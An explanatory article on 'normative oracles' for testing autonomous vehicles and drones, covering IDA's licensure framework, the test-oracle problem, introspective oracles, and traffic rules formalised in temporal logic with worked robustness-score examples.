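# Normative oracles for testing autonomous systems

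## Why is it hard to say what an autonomous system should have done?

Testing an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a drone that plans its own route, means putting it in a situation, recording what it does and judging whether it did the right thing. Software engineers call the means of making that judgement a test oracle. For an ordinary program, the oracle can be as simple as an answer somebody worked out beforehand. An autonomous system picks its own course of action in circumstances its designers only partly foresaw, and often nobody has written down what it ought to do in them. The term "normative oracle" comes from *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), which proposes a way to judge military systems of this kind. It was written at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research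 centres for the US government. The proposal borrows its vocabulary from software testing, where the difficulty is older and easier to see.

### A program with a known answer

A *system under test* is the thing whose behaviour a tester wants to judge, such as a program that squares numbers. Entering 3 and waiting for the output is one *test case*. If the program prints 9, it passes, because the output must equal the input multiplied by itself. That rule is the *test oracle*. The *trace* is the time-stamped record of what the system and its surroundings did during the test. The squaring program's trace holds one input and one output, while a car's would hold the position and speed of the car and of everything near it, recorded many times a second.

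*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formalises these ideas. It defines a test as a sequence of stimuli and observed responses, in which at least one response follows a stimulus. A stimulus can be anything that affects the system's behaviour, including its settings and sensor inputs, and a response can be anything a tester can observe, including the heat the machine gives off. A test oracle $D$ is a function that takes such a sequence and returns true or false. It may be a partial function, which gives no verdict on some sequences. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead.

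The survey also defines an imaginary oracle $G$, the *ground truth*, which always gives the right verdict. A real oracle $D$ is sound if everything it accepts is correct, $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. Suppose the tester of the squaring program checks only that the output is never negative. That oracle is complete, because the square of an ordinary number is never negative, but it is badly unsound, because a program that answered 10 to every input would pass. Barr and colleagues concede that nobody can know $G$ except in the most trivial cases. Squaring is one of those cases, but driving through a town is far from trivial.

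### Programs written to find the answer

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. A few years later, Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs for which testers have no oracle, and called them "non-testable." People write these programs to find answers they don't already know, as when they simulate the airflow around a new wing.

Weyuker described two partial remedies. She and her colleague Davis proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written independently by a separate team. If the two versions produce different outputs, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong if the teams made the same mistake. Weyuker also observed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1. An output of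 4.2 for cos(72) must therefore be wrong, but this check would miss an incorrect output of 0.5.

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from. The examples in the third column apply their categories to the squaring program.

| Kind of oracle | Source of the verdict | For the squaring program | Publications |
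|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of what the program must do | Output equals input times input | 317 |
| Derived | Other material, such as documentation or an earlier version | Output matches the previous release | 245 |
| Implicit | Faults that count as faults in nearly any program | No crash | 76 |
| Human | A person's knowledge and judgement | Someone looks at the answer | 56 |

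The last row shows the amount of research on coping without an automated oracle. Much of this research is about reducing how much people have to check.

A specified oracle is the best option when a specification exists, but specifications are often missing or quickly go out of date. Derived oracles, which include metamorphic testing (checking relations between several runs of the same program), partly make up for this, but one based on an earlier version of the program will accept any errors that version contained. Implicit oracles are easy to apply and need no knowledge of what the program is for, but without that knowledge they catch little. Even they depend on context, since a crash may be the desired result for a tool built to find crashes. When no other oracle works, a person has to judge using expectations and norms that nobody has formalised, which takes too long for millions of tests.

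### What changes when the system chooses

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, report the consensus of a working group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. In their account, people tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system decides how. They consider a robot in an assembly plant merely automated, even if it is sophisticated and works without supervision, because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. Autonomy, as they define it, requires both independent decisions and a complex, unpredictable environment.

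A tester of an ordinary vehicle only has to show that it faithfully carries out commands, such as turning its wheels when the driver turns the steering wheel. Tate and colleagues point out that an autonomous system must also "command itself", so the tester has to ask whether the vehicle should have turned at all.

An autonomous system often has more than one good option. A drone with orders to photograph a bridge might approach from either bank, and both flights could be satisfactory. An oracle that stored only one of these paths would wrongly fail the other. It needs the *acceptable set*, meaning all the behaviours that would count as correct in that situation. Replaying an earlier success does not help much either. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes path planners that generate candidate routes at random and pick the one with the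 best score. In a small laboratory test, an engineer may be able to control the random numbers and get the same route twice, but a complete robot is so sensitive to its starting conditions that exact repetition can be essentially impossible. A difference from the previous run then does not indicate a fault, so the simplest kind of derived oracle stops working.

The acceptable set also depends on the circumstances. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives an example in which systems engineers try to write a requirement that a robot arm should avoid objects while it grasps a tool. The requirement "the arm shall not contact objects" would forbid the arm to pick up the tool, and a list of objects to avoid would omit something that later turns up in the workspace. The engineers may then delete the requirement as untestable,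 which leaves the designer with almost no guidance. According to the guidebook, a complete requirement has to state both the available actions and the circumstances in which each one is right. That might be feasible for an arm at a bench, but it is much harder for a vehicle whose designers do not know where it will go. The guidebook also mentions an autonomous ground vehicle built for American roads that the military later needs in the United Kingdom, where keeping to the right would be dangerous.

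Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, accept that a good decision usually means following the rule, as in stopping at a red light, but may occasionally mean overriding it, as when a car moves briefly onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They add that the reason for an action can matter as much as the action. For example, one car might speed because it has the limit wrong, and another because its software has calculated that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid an accident. If the test records only positions and speeds, the two cars may leave identical traces, so an oracle meant to tell them apart needs some record of what happened inside the software.

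Leahy and colleagues think the difficulty is that people handle such cases by being reasonable, and what is obviously reasonable to a person in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements. They also count legal, ethical and social considerations as part of the situation. A care robot might correctly diagnose that a patient needs help and still have to decide how to explain this, and whether to call in someone else to persuade the patient. They also regard defining a "correct" decision as an open challenge when a system has only a minimal picture of its surroundings.

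Some autonomous systems keep learning after deployment, so they may later respond differently to an input they once handled well. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change, but it could make the vehicle perform badly on any brown terrain. The Department describes test results for such systems as only a snapshot, though it notes that learning in the field is not yet widespread. Learning seems to be less of a problem for the oracle than for its past verdicts, because the standard for good driving need not change when the car does, but an earlier pass may no longer apply.

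### More situations than anyone can test

Engineers use the term *state-space explosion* for the growth in the number of distinct conditions a system can be in. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a later IDA study, starts with an anti-lock braking system, where this does not occur. The system decides whether to pump the brakes by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold. It does this without supervision, but the decision has so few dimensions that standard tests can cover it. A more capable machine combines several kinds of sensor data into a model of the world, works out possible courses of action and selects one based on its mission and its own condition. Its behaviour depends on the combination of its current inputs, memory, mission and available options.

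The Department of Defense's guidebook lists ten weather factors that might matter to an autonomous system, from temperature to sun angle, and about eight for terrain. If each factor could take only four values, there would be about a million combinations for weather alone and about 69 billion for weather and terrain together. Running all 69 billion in simulation, at one test per second, would take more than 2,000 years. These figures leave out traffic, bystanders, teammates, enemies and the timing of events. The guidebook puts the total for all conditions and scenarios at billions to trillions.

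Most products can be tested on a sample of situations, just as a pollster can learn a good deal about millions of voters from a thousand chosen at random. Sparrow and colleagues argue that sampling fails for autonomous systems because the relevant sampling distributions are likely to be unknown. To estimate how often a system will fail in use, a tester has to draw situations roughly as often as the system will meet them, and nobody has those frequencies for a new machine on a new mission. An adversary makes the problem worse by seeking out situations that the system handles badly, but the argument holds even without one. Sparrow and colleagues also argue that these systems respond to their inputs in a highly nonlinear way, so good behaviour in two similar situations is weak evidence about a third that lies between them. Statistical designs that spread a limited number of tests across the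 space of possible situations therefore cannot guarantee adequate coverage.

The point about unknown distributions is probably strongest for the military systems that IDA had in mind. A company whose driverless cars cover the same streets every day can measure much of what they encounter, and it should be able to learn something about ordinary driving from sampling. It will learn much less about rare events, which its records cover least well and which account for many of the worst outcomes.

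Sparrow and colleagues recommend searching the space efficiently for regions where the system behaves badly, instead of aiming for coverage, but warn that this may not be sufficient. They also want instruments inside the machine. When an autonomous vehicle hits a stationary fire engine, engineers cannot tell from the outward record whether the software failed to perceive the obstacle, reasoned wrongly about it, or selected a bad action, and they need to know which before they can fix it. The Institute for Defense Analyses has elsewhere concluded that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every decision context that an autonomous system could face.

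This coverage problem is separate from the oracle problem, although each makes the other worse. Even a laboratory that could run all 69 billion tests would need a verdict on each one. An automated search for failures also needs many verdicts quickly, because without them it cannot distinguish a failure from an unusual success. Human judges are too slow for that, and nobody can write out the expected behaviour for each scenario in advance.

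### Certification, licensure and safety cases

The verdicts matter because someone eventually has to decide whether to deploy the system. Fisher and colleagues define *certification* as the process in which an independent body determines whether a system complies with the applicable regulations, and they describe this assessment as more legal than scientific.

*Licensure* is permission to use a system for stated missions in stated conditions. The authority can widen that permission as evidence accumulates. Tate and colleagues compare it to a driver's licence, which allows the holder to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes and reflects sufficient assurance rather than proof. The Department of Defense now describes a similar approach called task-based certification, in which a system qualifies for a few tasks first and for more as it matures, much as human operators do.

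A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tate and colleagues use a broader version, the *dependability case*, which also covers properties such as security, reliability and mission performance. It consists of an explicit claim about the system, relevant evidence, and an argument connecting the two. The evidence can include how the developers built the system, what they have proved about its software and how it has performed in earlier use. It also includes test results, each of which depends on an oracle.

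## What is a normative oracle?

Tate and colleagues define a normative oracle as "a mechanism for assessing the desirability of a particular observed system behavior." They start from assertions, which programmers already use. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition while the program runs, such as whether a number is non-negative, and halts the program if the check fails. Assertions usually concern small internal details. The IDA proposal extends the idea to hardware (the voltage on a circuit is within bounds) and simple behaviour (the airspeed is within 3% of its target), and then to the conduct of a whole vehicle, or of a vehicle and its operator working as a team. In each case, testers compare what the system did with a standard that is independent of the system.

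### The answer key, the grader and the score

A normative oracle consists of a standard that defines desirable and undesirable behaviour, a method for comparing observed behaviour with that standard, and a way of describing the result, perhaps as a number. IDA loosely calls these "the answer key," "the grader," and "the score." The oracle's inputs are measurements of the system's states and actions, a description of the situation, and the mission's goals.

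Tate and colleagues give the definition only in words, but it is easy to write as a function. Let $\tau$ be the trace, $s$ the situation and $m$ the mission. Let $N(s,m)$ be the standard that applies to that mission in that situation, $C$ the comparison, and $R$ the rule that turns the result of the comparison into a score. The oracle $O$ is then

$$O(\tau, s, m) = R\big(C(\tau, N(s, m))\big)$$

Suppose a drone's mission requires it to fly at 20 metres per second. With a tolerance of 3%, the standard allows speeds between 19.4 and 20.6. If the trace shows that the drone reached 20.9, the comparison gives a largest deviation of 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the standard allows. The score could be "fail", or it could be −0.3. The number is more informative because it shows how far the drone exceeded the limit. A drone that reached 25 would also fail, but its score would be −4.4.

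The situation and the mission are separate inputs because the same movements can deserve different scores when either one changes. The American vehicle that keeps to the right in the United Kingdom shows this for the situation. For the mission, a drone that circles a bridge for an hour may be behaving correctly if its orders were to photograph the bridge, but not if it was carrying blood to a hospital.

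The definition doesn't require an oracle to be software. Tate and colleagues expect to automate many oracles, but they also allow some to have a person in the loop and others to consist entirely of experts' subjective opinions. A driving examiner with a marking sheet would fit the definition, because the sheet is the standard, the examiner makes the comparison, and the total is the score. They think any aspect of behaviour can have a normative oracle if it is possible to tell good from bad. This criterion is very broad, but it seems to exclude a bare comparison with the previous release, because an older version shows only what the system used to do.

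### Judging is often easier than choosing

Some oracles can only recognise a bad outcome after it has happened. IDA's example is a vehicle that has to cross rough terrain. Choosing a good path is difficult, since the vehicle must predict from its sensors whether distant ground will support it and compare many routes. It is much easier to write an oracle that gives a low score to any vehicle that gets stuck, and its author does not need to know which route was best.

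An oracle with a graded score can also rank behaviours. Suppose two vehicles cross the terrain, one in 20 minutes and the other in 50 minutes with a damaged wheel. An oracle that checks only for stuck vehicles would pass both, while a ranking oracle would score the faster, undamaged vehicle higher. Developers could use the ranking to see whether a new version is better. An automated search for failures could also use it to move towards situations where the scores get worse, even before finding an outright failure.

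According to Tate and colleagues, the most powerful normative oracles compare a system's behaviour with the ideal behaviour in the circumstances. Somebody has to state beforehand what the system should do, but the oracle can then flag a vehicle's wrong turn as it happens, rather than an hour later when the vehicle is stuck. The oracle also has to allow every acceptable route, not just one ideal route.

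Unlike the system it judges, an oracle can use the outcome, take more time, and, in a simulation, consult an exact map of the terrain. It also has only one path to examine. But these advantages help most when the failure is obvious. If a vehicle drives over a frozen lake and the ice happens to hold, the outcome is good, but the decision may have been reckless. To score the decision, an oracle would need to consider what the vehicle could have detected about the ice and which other routes were open, and that is most of the original planning problem. Similarly, judging whether 50 minutes was too long requires some idea of how quickly a good planner could have made the crossing.

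Judging may also get harder as systems improve. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, asks for methods "to differentiate brilliance from blunders", especially for more sophisticated systems. An odd-looking route might be a mistake, or the planner might have found something that the judge missed. A bad enough outcome would show that the route was a mistake, but a good outcome might not show that it was a sound choice, as with the frozen lake.

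### The normative model

A single oracle usually covers one requirement. IDA calls the whole set of oracles for a system its *normative model* and proposes turning as much of it as possible into executable code. The model is part of a larger test arrangement that also includes physical copies of the system and a software testbed that runs the system's real code in a virtual environment.

At a minimum, the normative model scores what the system does. Ideally, it can also specify the preferred behaviour, given a description of the mission and its context. Tate and colleagues suggest that, early in development, the testbed could then use the normative model in place of modules that do not exist yet. For example, if engineers had finished a steering module but had no route planner, the normative model could supply the routes that a good planner ought to produce.

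In one appendix to the companion volume by Tate and colleagues, "normative model" means only the part of the oracle that generates the expected behaviour. A separate "assessor" compares this with the observed behaviour and scores it. The score could be as coarse as "no good, good, great" or as fine as 8.271 out of 10. In the main paper, the normative model both generates the expected behaviour and assesses the observed behaviour against it.

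Several other things that engineers build for an autonomous system can look like a normative model, but they answer different questions.

| | Question it answers | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Normative model | How good was this behaviour, and what would have been better? | Users' requirements |
| Simulator | What would happen next in these surroundings? | Physics, maps, and models of other people and machines |
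| Design specification | How should the parts of this system work? | The engineers' design choices |
| The system's own planner | What should I do now? | Sensor data, stored knowledge and the mission |

A simulator can predict that a vehicle will slide down a slope, but that prediction does not establish whether sliding is acceptable. Engineers build simulators from the bottom up, out of the parts of the system and its environment, whereas Tate and colleagues want them to build normative oracles from the top down, starting with what users need. The normative model can therefore leave out detailed physics and sensing, because it needs only an idealised account of how the system should behave.

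The difference between the requirements and the design matters most when a system works as designed and the result is still bad. Sparrow and colleagues describe the radar in Tesla's driver-assistance system, which as of 2018 gave many false alarms for stationary objects when the car was moving. To avoid constant unnecessary braking, the designers had the system ignore radar returns from stationary objects and left those objects to the human driver. The system had therefore probably behaved as intended when Teslas ran into stationary fire engines. An oracle based on the design would have passed it, but one based on a requirement that car and driver together should not hit obstacles would have failed it, and might have led the designers to reconsider the division of labour.

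Using the system's own planner as the standard would be worse still. A planner picks the route that scores best by its own criteria, so if testers used the same criteria, nearly every choice would look excellent. If the planner gave too little weight to soft ground, the test would too. A normative model that specifies preferred behaviour resembles a planner, but it can use information the vehicle lacks, and it does not have to run on the vehicle's computer in real time. Its value depends on whether someone wrote it independently. For the same reason, IDA stops calling a check an oracle once developers have built it into the product.

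### Three levels of behaviour

Tate and colleagues divide normative oracles into three levels and illustrate them with a driverless car. The lowest level covers the behaviour of components, such as the voltage on a circuit or the operation of an algorithm. The engineers who designed the car can write these oracles fairly easily because they already have beliefs about why their design works and what each part should do. The oracles resemble ordinary test instruments, and the main challenge is to add them without disturbing the system. For instance, software that records too much could slow the process it is recording.

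This level fits awkwardly with the idea of deriving oracles from requirements rather than from the design, because the right voltage depends on the circuit the engineers chose. IDA treats such standards as derived requirements. The voltage matters because of what users need the car to do, but the design determines the permitted range. A car can therefore satisfy every component oracle and still drive badly if its design is wrong.

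The highest level concerns the mission. The car should obey traffic laws and not cause or suffer accidents. These requirements apply to driverless cars of any design, and Tate and colleagues consider the oracles for them straightforward. That seems right for collisions but optimistic for traffic law, which a good driver may occasionally have to break.

Between these levels lies what they call "good driving." Oracles at this level test whether the car hesitates too long before pulling out from a stop sign or a green light, plans routes with too many left turns at busy times of day, or makes passengers uncomfortable when it speeds up and slows down. A car could do all of these things without breaking a law, hitting anything or having a faulty component. These oracles test whether the engineers chose the right design, while component oracles test whether they implemented it correctly.

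IDA expects the middle level to be the hardest, partly because no single sensor can measure good driving. A five-second pause at a green light is sensible if a pedestrian is still crossing but irritating if the road is empty, so an oracle for hesitation has to account for the whole scene. An oracle for left turns, which in America cross oncoming traffic, has to account for the entire trip, the time of day and the alternative routes. Comfort is partly a matter of opinion. The standards may also depend on the design, since a car whose sensors reach further down the road can reasonably pull out sooner. Tate and colleagues found that most development projects neither wrote formal standards for such behaviour nor had instruments to observe it.

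There will also be many of these oracles, so automation would be useful and perhaps necessary, even though many of the judgements currently need a person. Software might be able to learn from people's verdicts. *Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing* (Chia, Kang and Timperley, 2025) outlines a conceptual framework for doing this with robots, but it does not show that learned oracles can judge good driving reliably.

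Tate and colleagues also expect the middle level to contribute most to a decision about licensure, partly because it shows whether the system performs as needed, and not merely as designed. Another likely reason is that it provides information on nearly every trip. Most test drives end without an accident, so an accident oracle usually returns the same result. An oracle for hesitation or harsh braking can distinguish between two uneventful drives, and a falling score might alert developers to a problem before it causes a crash. This early warning is only possible if the score is related to safety, and a smoother ride isn't always safer, since a car that never brakes hard may be failing to do so when it should.

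Oracles for teamwork between people and machines raise similar problems. There is little collaboration to judge when a person steers a vehicle by remote control or when the vehicle works entirely alone. According to the companion volume, the rules of interaction are likely to be most complex between these extremes, where person and machine share a task and each must decide when to give an order, volunteer information or ask for help. Several ways of sharing the work may be equally good, so these oracles also need an acceptable set.

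### Looking inside the system

Tate and colleagues call an oracle "introspective" if it compares a system's internal state with expectations of what that state should be and how it should change over time. Their example is a machine-learning system, which stores what it has learned as numerical weights and adjusts them with experience. The adjustments should shrink as the system settles on a solution. Suppose that one weight takes the values 0.70, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 in successive rounds of learning, while in another system the same weight alternates between 0.70 and 0.30. If $w_t$ is the weight after round $t$, an introspective oracle could monitor the size of the change, $|w_{t+1} - w_t|$, and give a low score if it does not approach zero. Under IDA, the second system would count as undependable even if all its choices so far had been reasonable.

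Passing this test would not prove much, because weights can settle on a bad solution as easily as a good one. Failing it may not be conclusive either, because a system that has to keep up with changing surroundings might have good reason to keep adjusting its weights. The companion volume adds that the behaviour an oracle expects of a learning system may need to depend on the system's experience, from novice to expert. This makes sense for something like fuel economy, but inexperience would not excuse a car for hitting a pedestrian.

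Introspective oracles can also separate different causes of the same event. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, considers a vehicle that crashes into a tree. The vehicle may have failed to detect the tree, or detected something without recognising it as a tree. It may have identified the tree but lacked the information that trees are impassable. It may also have had all the right information and planned a bad path, or chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse.

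An oracle based only on the outcome would give all five crashes the same low score, although they need different repairs. The deliberate crash may need none, since hitting a tree could be the right decision if the alternative was hitting a child. In that case, the internal evidence shows that the score was wrong, or at least that the standard was too simple.

Sparrow and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a 2018 accident in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Early reports suggested that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian but had not tried to avoid a collision. Writing before the investigation had finished, Sparrow and colleagues suggested that the vehicle might have mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless like a plastic bag, misjudged where the pedestrian was, or predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. It might also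 have identified the danger correctly and left the response to the human safety driver. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need a record of the vehicle's internal picture of the world before and during the accident.

Even with such a record, somebody has to decide what the machine's internal model of the world should have contained. Sparrow and colleagues point out that this model will usually be nothing like a person's, and that the information the machine needs depends on the mission. Comparing the model with reality is not enough, because a model can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose a car's model contains correct information about the grip of its wheels, but nothing about temperature or recent weather. An oracle that checked only for false information would pass the model, but the car might still brake badly on ice.

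Internal evidence might justify confidence in a system beyond the situations that testers have tried. Tate argues that certifiers could trust a system in new situations if it has consistently acted "for the right reasons." This is attractive because testers can cover only a tiny fraction of what an autonomous system may encounter. But it assumes that testers can recognise the right reasons in a machine that represents the world very differently from a person. If they use a standard modelled too closely on human thinking, they might fail a system for reaching good decisions in an unfamiliar way.

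### How far the term spread

The word "normative" was already used in this field before IDA's proposal. Hess, Agarwal and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it in the title of *Normative and Descriptive Models for Test & Evaluation* (2010), a paper on unmanned and autonomous military systems. Tate and colleagues also saw similar ideas in earlier research on software, citing, for example, a 2009 method by Nguyen and colleagues that tests autonomous programs against quality criteria set by their stakeholders.

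The term "normative oracle" barely spread after 2016, even within IDA. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) lists the original proposal among its references but does not use the term. It instead discusses *cognitive instrumentation*, which means measuring the internal states of the software that makes a system's decisions. Tate's 2019 summary is partly based on the original proposal but does not use the term either.

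The ideas have lasted better than the term "normative oracle". The Department of Defense now recommends cognitive instrumentation, although it concedes that resources for it are lacking. It separately recommends measuring autonomous systems against the standards that human operators have to meet. In IDA's terms, instrumentation contributes to the trace and the human standards can serve as an answer key. Researchers in automated driving have developed traffic-rule monitors and computational models of competent drivers, which fit IDA's definition but have other names.

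An oracle needs both measurements of the system and a standard to compare them with. Haugh and colleagues note that a complete description of a system's internal state will generally be too complex for anyone to understand, while too small a selection of measurements will not explain its behaviour. The standard is the part that IDA developed least. The appendix on "Normative Oracle Generation" describes what the oracles should do and what kinds of requirements they need, but it contains no algorithm for generating them. Tate and colleagues call automated support for generating oracles a high-value area for research, and the appendix on simulation describes the use of simulation to evaluate systems against a normative oracle as still in its infancy. According to the main paper, a more basic obstacle is that the requirements development projects normally produce are not complete, unambiguous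 or testable enough for a computer to turn into oracles.

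## How are requirements and laws turned into an oracle that can run?

The companion volume by Tate and colleagues includes an appendix, by David Scheidt and Christine Piatko, on writing requirements that testers can check. Its main example is a driverless tractor-trailer, and one of the requirements is that it stop at stop signs. Later research on German traffic law deals with the same requirement, so readers can follow it from everyday language to a formula that a computer can apply to a trace.

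### From a stop sign to its components

Scheidt and Piatko describe a six-step process. Engineers first specify the whole truck with three kinds of measure. *Measures of performance* are pass or fail, such as whether the brakes stop the truck within a set distance of a red light. *Measures of effectiveness* describe how well the truck did its job, such as how late it arrived. *Suitability measures* describe the conditions in which it should work. For example, it may use federal and state roads but not drive off-road, and the pressure in each tyre must be between 50 and 60 psi. A system can do well by one measure and badly by another. A delivery drone that looks for an address by sweeping an area at random will eventually find it and pass on performance, but its parcels will be late.

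The second step covers decisions. A decision requirement has three parts: the data available to the system, the decision it should produce, and the environment in which that decision is suitable. For a truck at a stop sign, the data might be the sign ahead and the truck's position, the decision is to stop, and the environment is a road with standard signs. Another requirement is that the truck should move off if and only if the way is clear. Scheidt and Piatko separate the decision from its execution, so a truck that decides to stop but slides past the line on worn brakes has met the decision requirement and failed a different one.

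Next, engineers list what might change. Poor light or damage could make the sign harder to detect. Other drivers respond to what the truck does, and driving habits differ between Rome and Columbus and may shift over time. Some requirements may therefore be temporary. The fourth step divides the work among the truck's components. To stop in the right place, the truck has to locate itself, the sign and the painted line, and plan a path to the line or to the back of a queue. It also has to detect cars in front, at the other signs, and on roads that have no sign.

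The fifth step assigns tests to the components. The sample plan tests the sign detector in simulation and in the laboratory, then on cars, and uses mathematical proofs for the route planner. In the sixth step, engineers record in a table what each component needs from the others. In the example, the car detector finds 99.999% of cars at 200 metres. The component that tracks cars needs that rate only at 150 metres, but the component that identifies crossing traffic needs it at 190. Engineers could tell from the table, without driving the truck, that if they switched to a detector with a range of 180 metres, the tracker would still work but the truck could no longer identify crossing traffic reliably.

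Checking a precise requirement can take a lot of testing. As an illustration, to be 95% confident that a detector finds 99.999% of signs, a tester would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss.

The process works better for components than for the truck as a whole. The sample specification leaves the metrics blank for "follows local traffic laws" and for moving off when the way is clear. The metric for the decision to stop is that the truck decides to stop, which only repeats the requirement. Scheidt and Piatko call their process conceptual and say that researchers still need to develop a common language for such requirements. To fill in the blanks, someone has to state exactly what a law requires at each moment.

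### Rules about time

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying software that keeps running and reacting to events. The operator "always", written $\mathbf{G}$, means that a condition holds at every moment of the trace. "Eventually within $t$ seconds", written $\mathbf{F}_{[0,t]}$, means that it holds at some moment in the next $t$ seconds. The simplest version, linear temporal logic, can express the order of events but not how long they last. Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic add durations.

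An oracle can use such a formula to return true or false, or it can calculate a *robustness score*, which is positive if the trace satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the score shows by how much. The calculation starts with a simple condition at one moment. For example, if a car must keep a gap of at least 40 metres and the gap is 50, the score is 10. "Always" takes the lowest score in the trace, because one bad moment is enough to break the rule, and "eventually" takes the highest score in its time window. "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" takes the higher.

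Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second and should stay two seconds behind, which is 40 metres at that speed. The trace records the gap once a second.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (metres) | 50 | 44 | 37 | 42 |
| Gap minus 40 | 10 | 4 | −3 | 2 |

If $g$ is the gap, one way to write the rule is "always at least 40 metres":

$$\mathbf{G}(g \ge 40)$$

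The lowest value in the bottom row is −3, so the car fails. Another author might write "whenever the gap falls below 40 metres, restore it within 3 seconds":

$$\mathbf{G}\big(g < 40 \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}(g \ge 40)\big)$$

"If A then B" is true when A is false or B is true, so its score is the higher of the scores for "not A" and B. After two seconds the gap is too short, but a second later it is 42 metres, which gives a score of 2. The scores for the four moments are 10, 4, 2 and 2. The lowest is positive, so the car passes. Both calculations are correct, so whether the same driving passes depends on how the rule is written.

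The second rule also allows dangerous lapses. If the gap had shrunk to 5 metres instead of 37, the score would still have been +2, because it depends on the recovery and not on how close the cars came. To allow only brief lapses that aren't dangerous, the rule's author could add "and always at least 20 metres". The original trace would still score +2, but the one with the 5-metre gap would score −15.

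A recording can also end too early to judge a rule. If the trace had stopped at 37 metres, the second rule would have given −3, although the car still had three seconds to recover. It would make more sense for the oracle to return no verdict. Scores for different rules are also hard to compare. A gap that is 3 metres too short and a speed that is 3 metres per second too high would both score −3, but they may not be equally serious. Anyone who combines the scores has to decide how much weight to give each unit.

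### Traffic law as formulas

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) proposed treating traffic rules as requirements for driverless cars, and argued that a car that provably always satisfies them cannot be held responsible for a collision. A program that checks for compliance is a normative oracle in IDA's sense, though it isn't called one.

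For stop signs, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) wrote such a check in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. German law says that a driver at the sign must stop and give way. They worked from the traffic code, court decisions, legal commentary and advice from lawyers, and arrived at a formula that amounts to the following, where $\mathbf{O}$ means "at some earlier moment":

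$$\mathbf{G}\big(\textit{crosses line at stop sign} \Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}(\textit{line just ahead} \wedge \textit{standing still})\big)$$

Under this rule, a car that crosses the line must first have stood still for three seconds, less than a metre short of it. "Standing still" means moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second. A driver who waits for two seconds fails, as does one who waits for three seconds but two metres short of the line. The rule does not apply where working traffic lights control the junction. A separate formula covers giving way.

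The other four rules in the study cover traffic lights, priority signs, left turns, and giving way to traffic from the right. Maierhofer and colleagues tested all the rules on more than 2,000 road users, some from recordings of two real junctions and others from simulations. In the recordings, almost everyone obeyed the rules on priority and left turns, and about 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule. Most of those who broke the stop-sign rule rolled slowly across the line or stopped on or just past it. In the simulations, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

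The 90% figure overstates how well drivers obeyed the rule. A rule of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a car that never meets a stop sign passes automatically. Fewer than half of the recorded cars crossed a stop line, so the 10% that broke the rule made up more than a fifth of the cars it applied to. An oracle should therefore report how often a rule applied as well as how often cars satisfied it.

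The rules also leave out much of what happens at a junction. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a clear view and did not consider pedestrians, cyclists or police officers directing traffic, so a car could hit a cyclist and still pass all five rules.

In an earlier study of motorways, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) extracted nine rules from German law, court decisions and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic codes. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, defined its terms mathematically, and then wrote it as a formula. They applied eight of the rules to more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds on German motorways.

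| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Obey speed limits, including those set by visibility | 77.9% |
| Do not brake hard unnecessarily | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 99.2% |
| Do not impede the flow of traffic | 99.8% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
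| All eight | 36.6% |

The ninth rule, on making room for cars joining the motorway, did not apply because the recordings contained no access ramps. Maierhofer and colleagues tried it on a constructed scene in which one vehicle broke it. The three scores of 100% show that those rules raised no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not that they would detect a violation, because nobody in the recordings stopped or turned round and no situation called for an emergency lane.

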